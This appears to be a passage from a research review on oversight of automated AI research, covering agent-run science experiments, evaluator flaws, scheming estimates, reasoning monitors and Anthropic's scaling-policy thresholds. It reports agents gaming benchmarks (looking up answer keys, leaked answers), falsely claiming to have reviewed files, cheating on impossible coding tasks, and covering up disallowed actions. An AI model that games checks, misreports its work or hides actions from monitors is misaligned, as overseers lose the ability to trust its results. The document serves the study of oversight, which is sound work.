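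Agents that choose their own research questions have similar trouble. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent produced five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers gave the papers favorable or borderline ratings for workshops but judged them not good enough for main conferences, and rated their novelty and generality low. One or two sentences describing the research area changed what kind of research the agent did, much as the choice of search space shaped the results of architecture search.

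### What 936 agents could check

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarizes a much larger experiment led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a website for research papers. Over 12 weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed one another's work. People supplied the topics, budgets and hardware, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

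The agents were good at checking numbers. They kept a record that linked 1.92 million reported figures to their source files. When agents recalculated main findings from saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

They were much worse at judging a paper from its text. In one test, agents that read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions discussed the limitation. The agent that edited the journal wrote that such referees cannot distinguish weaknesses a paper discloses from those it hides.

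Running code made the reviews far more informative, because nobody could have known from the text alone which criticisms would overturn a study's main conclusion. One editor turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. About half of the major criticisms (77 of 156) overturned the main conclusion, as did a fifth of the minor ones (24 of 120).

Reading the code also helped. The agent editor examined three submissions and within 15 minutes found that the code in each didn't match its claims. One program checked answers by looking them up in the answer key, and another replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own study, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

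Agents often misinterpreted numbers that were correct. In 68% of 552 abstracts reporting no significant effect, they treated this as proof that there was no effect, although a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Some agents also plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Rerunning the code would reproduce both results without correcting the mistakes.

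Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) describes the agents' research as more rigorous than human research but much less novel. The evidence for greater rigor is weak. Two AI judges scored 202 agent papers about 2 points higher for rigor, on a 10-point scale, than similar human papers. However, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. The judges also read only the text, and 21 other text-only judging setups in the same study failed a simple test with scrambled words.

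The novelty gap was small in the judges' ratings (0.39 points) but large in a direct comparison of papers on continual learning, the study of how models learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Of 166 human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. A proposed fix beat the strongest existing method in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies. However, all the human papers had been accepted at major conferences, which favor new methods and reject most submissions, so a comparison with typical human research would probably show a smaller gap.

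The reviewing agents may also misreport their own work. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open every file, and in about four-fifths of those it didn't tell the user. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in these undisclosed cases as in runs where they opened every file.

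Agents can be very good at finding known kinds of error. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) planted errors in public policy papers. The best models found about 30% of them in early 2025 and 99% by July 2026. But unlike finding a planted error, deciding what an unexpected result means often has no known answer.

### What carries over from narrower searches

The need for a good evaluator carries over most clearly. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) describes agents that chose their own directions in mathematics, where people can check constructions and proofs exactly. The agents found new results on five problems, including a new infinite family of Kakeya sets, and wrote theorems explaining how their constructions work. Agents can therefore choose their own directions and still produce reliable discoveries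 when there is a firm way to check them.

Good benchmarks played a similar role in the alignment project. When agents improved a model on only one benchmark, the gains did not generalize. People had selected several benchmarks for each failure and manually inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate. Much of the human expertise had therefore gone into the evaluator before the search began, which may explain why human ideas added so little later on, while mathematicians' expertise had greatly improved AlphaEvolve's results.

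AI agents that carry out research also rely on known ideas. ASI-Arch's successful designs, for example, came mostly from its reading list and earlier experiments. Human designers borrow from published work too, and the evidence is mixed on whether they do better. The result depends on whether the comparison uses quick proposals, as in the alignment project, or finished papers from major conferences.

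Exploits also occur when AI agents carry out research, and they are harder to remove. When a cache policy kept every token, a length check exposed the false score, and the researchers could discard it. In InnovationEval, the lucky scores came from real training runs, but the reports described them misleadingly. An evaluator that scores each run correctly would not detect this, so someone has to compare the report with the full list of runs.

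Readable explanations are also less reliable as evidence when AI agents write them. People explained Lion and the best AutoML-Zero program by removing parts and testing what changed. A research agent can write a fluent account of why its method works without running such tests, and the InnovationEval reports described mechanisms that contributed little. An agent's account may still be a good starting point, but people need experiments to know whether it is true.

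Checking all this takes time that researchers may not have. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), researchers let groups of agents work on topics of varying breadth. They write that they don't have enough time to judge which results to trust, and that they may lack the ability to judge some of them. They cite a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK. Among those who save time by using AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

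## What would oversight of automated AI research require?

Oversight would require people to keep some tests inaccessible to the agents and to make time to understand the results that later work depends on. Even then, they would have no simple way to score a new AI system's safety. Anthropic has promised several relevant measures and lets outsiders review some of its work, but the public can't see much of the evidence.

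### Handing over research that has a score

On the most optimistic view, people can hand research over to agents wherever success is measurable, because they can then use a benchmark instead of fallible human judgment to determine what works. Some evidence supports this. Agents made large gains on ten alignment failures that people had turned into benchmarks, and agents doing mathematics were most reliable where a computer could check the answer.

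Using a benchmark still requires human judgment, but people exercise it when they design the benchmark instead of when they review each result. Their judgment can be wrong there too. About 40 of KernelBench's 250 tasks had flaws, and in the search that produced Lion, proxy scores improved while results on a larger task got worse. A flaw in a benchmark can do more damage than misjudging a single result, because it can affect every candidate and the search favors candidates that benefit from it.

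The position also has an awkward consequence for safety. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy tasks, where they may not. They point out that research to make models more capable mostly aims at things that are easy to measure. Researchers train a model, run a benchmark, change the training and repeat.

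Unlike capabilities research, alignment research has no direct measure of success, because nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to cause serious harm and see what it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how well the results apply to powerful ones. If companies automate whatever they can measure, capabilities research will probably speed up before much of the research meant to make it safe.

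### Errors that reviewers tend to miss

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research is most dangerous where human judgment is unreliable. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps establish that the next one is safe. The plan produces an estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. Even if no agent sabotages the work, a mistake in this estimate could lead people to deploy a dangerous model. In most sciences, later experiments correct such mistakes, but here the correction could come too late.

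Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find than human researchers' mistakes. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also produce more work than people have time to read, and may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

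This is mostly an argument about future systems, not a measured comparison of agents with people. Parts of it fit existing evidence, since larger searches also tend to find exploits that checks miss. Bowkis and colleagues also cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

Two results are more encouraging, but neither shows that agents can judge an unfamiliar danger in a more capable model. AI reviewers found nearly all the errors planted in policy papers, but people had chosen which errors to plant. The gains in the alignment project carried over to new tests, but the project dealt with known failures in small models, and researchers could provoke those failures safely as often as they liked.

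### Ten papers that share an assumption

Correct papers can still add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming, but may all depend on the same theory of how models behave.

Suppose people start with a 20% probability that the model is scheming. A safe model would pass the test in all ten papers, while a scheming model would pass each test half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming model has about a 0.1% chance of passing them all. If the model does pass them all, the probability that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,000.

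Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case every model passes every test. A scheming model's chance of passing all ten is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.101

and the probability that a model that passed is scheming is about 1 in 40, or a hundred times as high. More papers based on the same theory would hardly lower it, so one good test of the theory itself would be worth more than all of them.

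Agents can make this problem worse because copies of the same model share weights and training data, so they have many of the same blind spots. An agent could select a few key papers for people to combine, but they would then have to trust its selection.

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents to make such judgments, and problems with both. People could train agents on related tasks that are easier to check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill transfers. But they can't measure how well it transfers unless they can already judge the harder task. People could also divide a difficult judgment into smaller ones, for example by having two AI systems debate until a person has to settle only one point. Some of those points would still be hard to judge, and existing methods don't combine correlated probabilities well.

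The researchers suggest comparing methods using finished research projects that are too recent for the agents to know about. InnovationEval tested invention this way, and the same approach could test whether agents draw the right conclusions from evidence.

### Asking for results that people can read

People could also require results in readable forms, such as short code or formulas, and set aside time to simplify them. This has worked well in some cases. Reading a short program led to better cap set constructions, and researchers replaced one learned rule for reinforcement learning with a formula.

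Readable results can still fail in ways nobody foresees, as Lion did on larger language models. Some learned rules may also have no short form. Simplifying code is most worthwhile when many later systems will use it, because people only have to do the work once.

For large bodies of research, Bowkis and colleagues propose "compactification", in which an agent would periodically write a few new papers that capture as much as possible of what a much larger collection had established. A separate agent would read only the new papers and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, and its accuracy would be the new papers' score. People would have less to read and fewer correlated results to combine.

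This proposal is itself a search with an evaluator, and the evaluator misses some flaws. A short version that accurately repeated a false conclusion would score well. A version that relied on hints that another copy of the same model understands but a person doesn't might also score well. Testing whether human readers can make the same predictions could reduce the second problem, but it would take more human time.

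Readable results also don't make the agents themselves understandable. On December 3, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted away from trying to explain networks completely by breaking them into parts, which has proved difficult. The team now focuses more on work that could improve safety within 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind.

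Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The monitor that caught cheating in the alignment project read the agents' reasoning, so it might catch less cheating by newer models. Anthropic already uses monitors that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

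### Accepting results that nobody can explain

A fourth position accepts results that nobody can explain, as long as people have tested or proved them well enough. In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) suggests pairing each claim the evidence supports with a stronger one it does not. For example, if a program passes its tests or a computer accepts a proof, this shows that the result meets the stated conditions, but not that people can explain how it works. The table applies Li's idea to results from earlier sections.

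| Result | Supported claim | Unsupported stronger claim |
|---|---|---|
| Kakeya sets in three dimensions | The bound on their size holds for infinitely many primes | No smaller sets exist |
| Lion | It looks for the lowest loss within a limit on the weights | It trains large language models better than AdamW |
| Disco103 | It did well on several benchmarks | It works well for any agent and any kind of input |
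| Methods from the alignment project | They reduced known failures in small models | They prevent unknown failures in larger models |

How much testing is enough depends on how much harm a failure would do. If Disco103 trains an agent badly, people can usually tell from the scores and switch to another rule. But if a new training method gives a model a harmful goal, the model might pass every test and cause damage only after people rely on it. Researchers can't yet rule this out with a proof, because there is no accepted formal definition of scheming.

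### What remains of the four points of control

People lose much of their control over the search space when agents design the experiments, because an agent that can write any code and read the literature isn't limited to a fixed list of parts. People can still choose the topic and limit the agent's computing budget, data and permissions. Bowkis and colleagues compare this role to that of a research funder. The choice of topic gives people real influence, since one or two sentences about a research area can change what kind of study an agent does, but they no longer know in advance what kinds of result are possible.

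Losing control of the evaluator would be more serious. If agents invent the measures they later optimize, a flaw in one measure spreads to all the research that uses it. However, people can test an evaluator they didn't write by giving it candidates they know are bad and checking whether it rejects them. In the cache search by Poudel and colleagues, submitting a policy that kept every token would have revealed the missing length check before the search started. People can also keep a separate set of tests that agents neither write nor see, and use it sparingly.

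It is easier for people to keep control over which results are used, because fewer results go into the next model than agents produce. But agents influence this choice when they decide which results to report and how to describe them. In InnovationEval, the agents' reports looked convincing until researchers compared them with the full records of the runs. People who approve a result therefore need access to the failed and repeated runs as well. When there are thousands of runs, they will need other AI systems to help read the records.

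People can still stop automated AI research by cutting off its computing power, but they need to know when to do so and be willing to accept the consequences. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve checked their searches about once a day or less often, which was enough because a failure would probably just waste some computing. Agents that work on a company's next model could do more damage in a day.

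Companies also worry about falling behind competitors. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. But pausing releases doesn't by itself stop agents inside the company from using unreleased models for research.

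### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework, sets a threshold for automated AI research. The company reaches it if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

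Doubling the speed means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Meeting the threshold would then require growth of roughly 9 × 9 = 81 times in a single year. Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily achieve this.

It has been hard to tell whether Anthropic has reached this point. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. In November, AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. That doesn't settle the question, because the policy's baseline is the pace expected without significant help from AI, rather than the previous year's pace.

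METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) explains that the company based this on its overall progress and its expectations for future models. The day before the filing, Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold.

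Acting on a forecast is more cautious than waiting for a model that clearly crosses the line. But deciding whether agents have sped up research this much is a fuzzy task, and the disagreement over the July models shows that even experts with extensive access can't read the answer off a test.

For this stage, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, misconduct by people or AI systems, and training that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. Its recommendations for the whole industry go further. Anthropic warns that AI systems may by then have done much of the research behind a company's risk assessment, so people should consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence. Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if careful developers paused while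 others continued, those with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances.

### What outsiders can see

Companies can use their most capable models for research before releasing them, so outside oversight depends on reports about internal use. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover any internal model that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research on the report's cutoff date. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than those it has publicly analyzed, it promises to publish an analysis within 30 days.

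Outside review is mandatory when a report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk. A decision based on expected future models may not trigger this requirement, because it does not identify a current model that has crossed the threshold.

METR has already reviewed some of Anthropic's work without waiting for such a trigger. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore can't fully check the reasoning behind the conclusions. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the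 disagreement.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents three measurements for regularly informing the public: how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. Their access will matter because a company's figures on oversight can include only the problems it has noticed.

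California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes some reporting compulsory. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest of these developers must send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law does not set a separate threshold for automated AI research.

### Measuring progress by computing power or loss

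A threshold based on computing power can miss capable models if algorithms improve quickly. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some of the most capable models at the time (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. Anthropic now recommends lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ operations, and McCandlish wants rules to depend on models' abilities and the speed of AI-assisted research as well.

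Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Limiting computing power could therefore slow automated research, even though the size of a single training run is a poor measure of the resulting model's capabilities.

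This also creates a problem for international agreements. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, discusses a proposal to publish new algorithms while monitoring every computing cluster large enough to use them. If better algorithms let smaller clusters train dangerous models, the monitoring could miss those clusters. A reply to the post notes that the disclosure covers most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest may have used more computing power.

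OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed tracking pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before further training. Companies could agree on limits and wait to cross each one until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behavior. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who is unsure that this is the right measure but prefers it to computing power, because more efficient use of computing seems to drive much of the acceleration.

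Kaplan supports work on shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but he describes drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect later reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Agents could therefore find a training method that makes a model much better at research without changing its pretraining loss. Direct tests of research ability would catch such gains, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

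The policies are still changing. Anthropic plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In its roadmap, the company acknowledges that rules against deploying dangerous models may also need to address how fast research moves.

### How far the analogy with older searches goes

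The main objection to applying the older record is that those searches returned small components, such as a network cell or a few lines of code, and people then decided whether to use them. Random mutation also couldn't understand its overseers or try to influence them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a possible future in which a model designs and develops its own successor. Such a model could know how people test it, and Lindsey reports that AI systems have already tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. We can't learn from Lion or a DARTS cell how often a capable model would do this or how well it would succeed.

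Many of the recorded failures required no understanding of the test. Self-copying programs, for example, evolved to behave differently while being tested. A proposer that understands the test can exploit the same flaws and look for others. Many research agents also produce components such as training methods and GPU kernels, so the older cases remain directly relevant to part of their work.

The recorded failures therefore apply to research agents more than the safeguards do. Hiding an evaluator's code, for example, may offer little protection against an agent that can guess how the test works. But research agents can also help people in ways that older searches could not. Random mutation can't explain a result or review another program, whereas AI systems helped prove that AlphaEvolve's Kakeya construction works.
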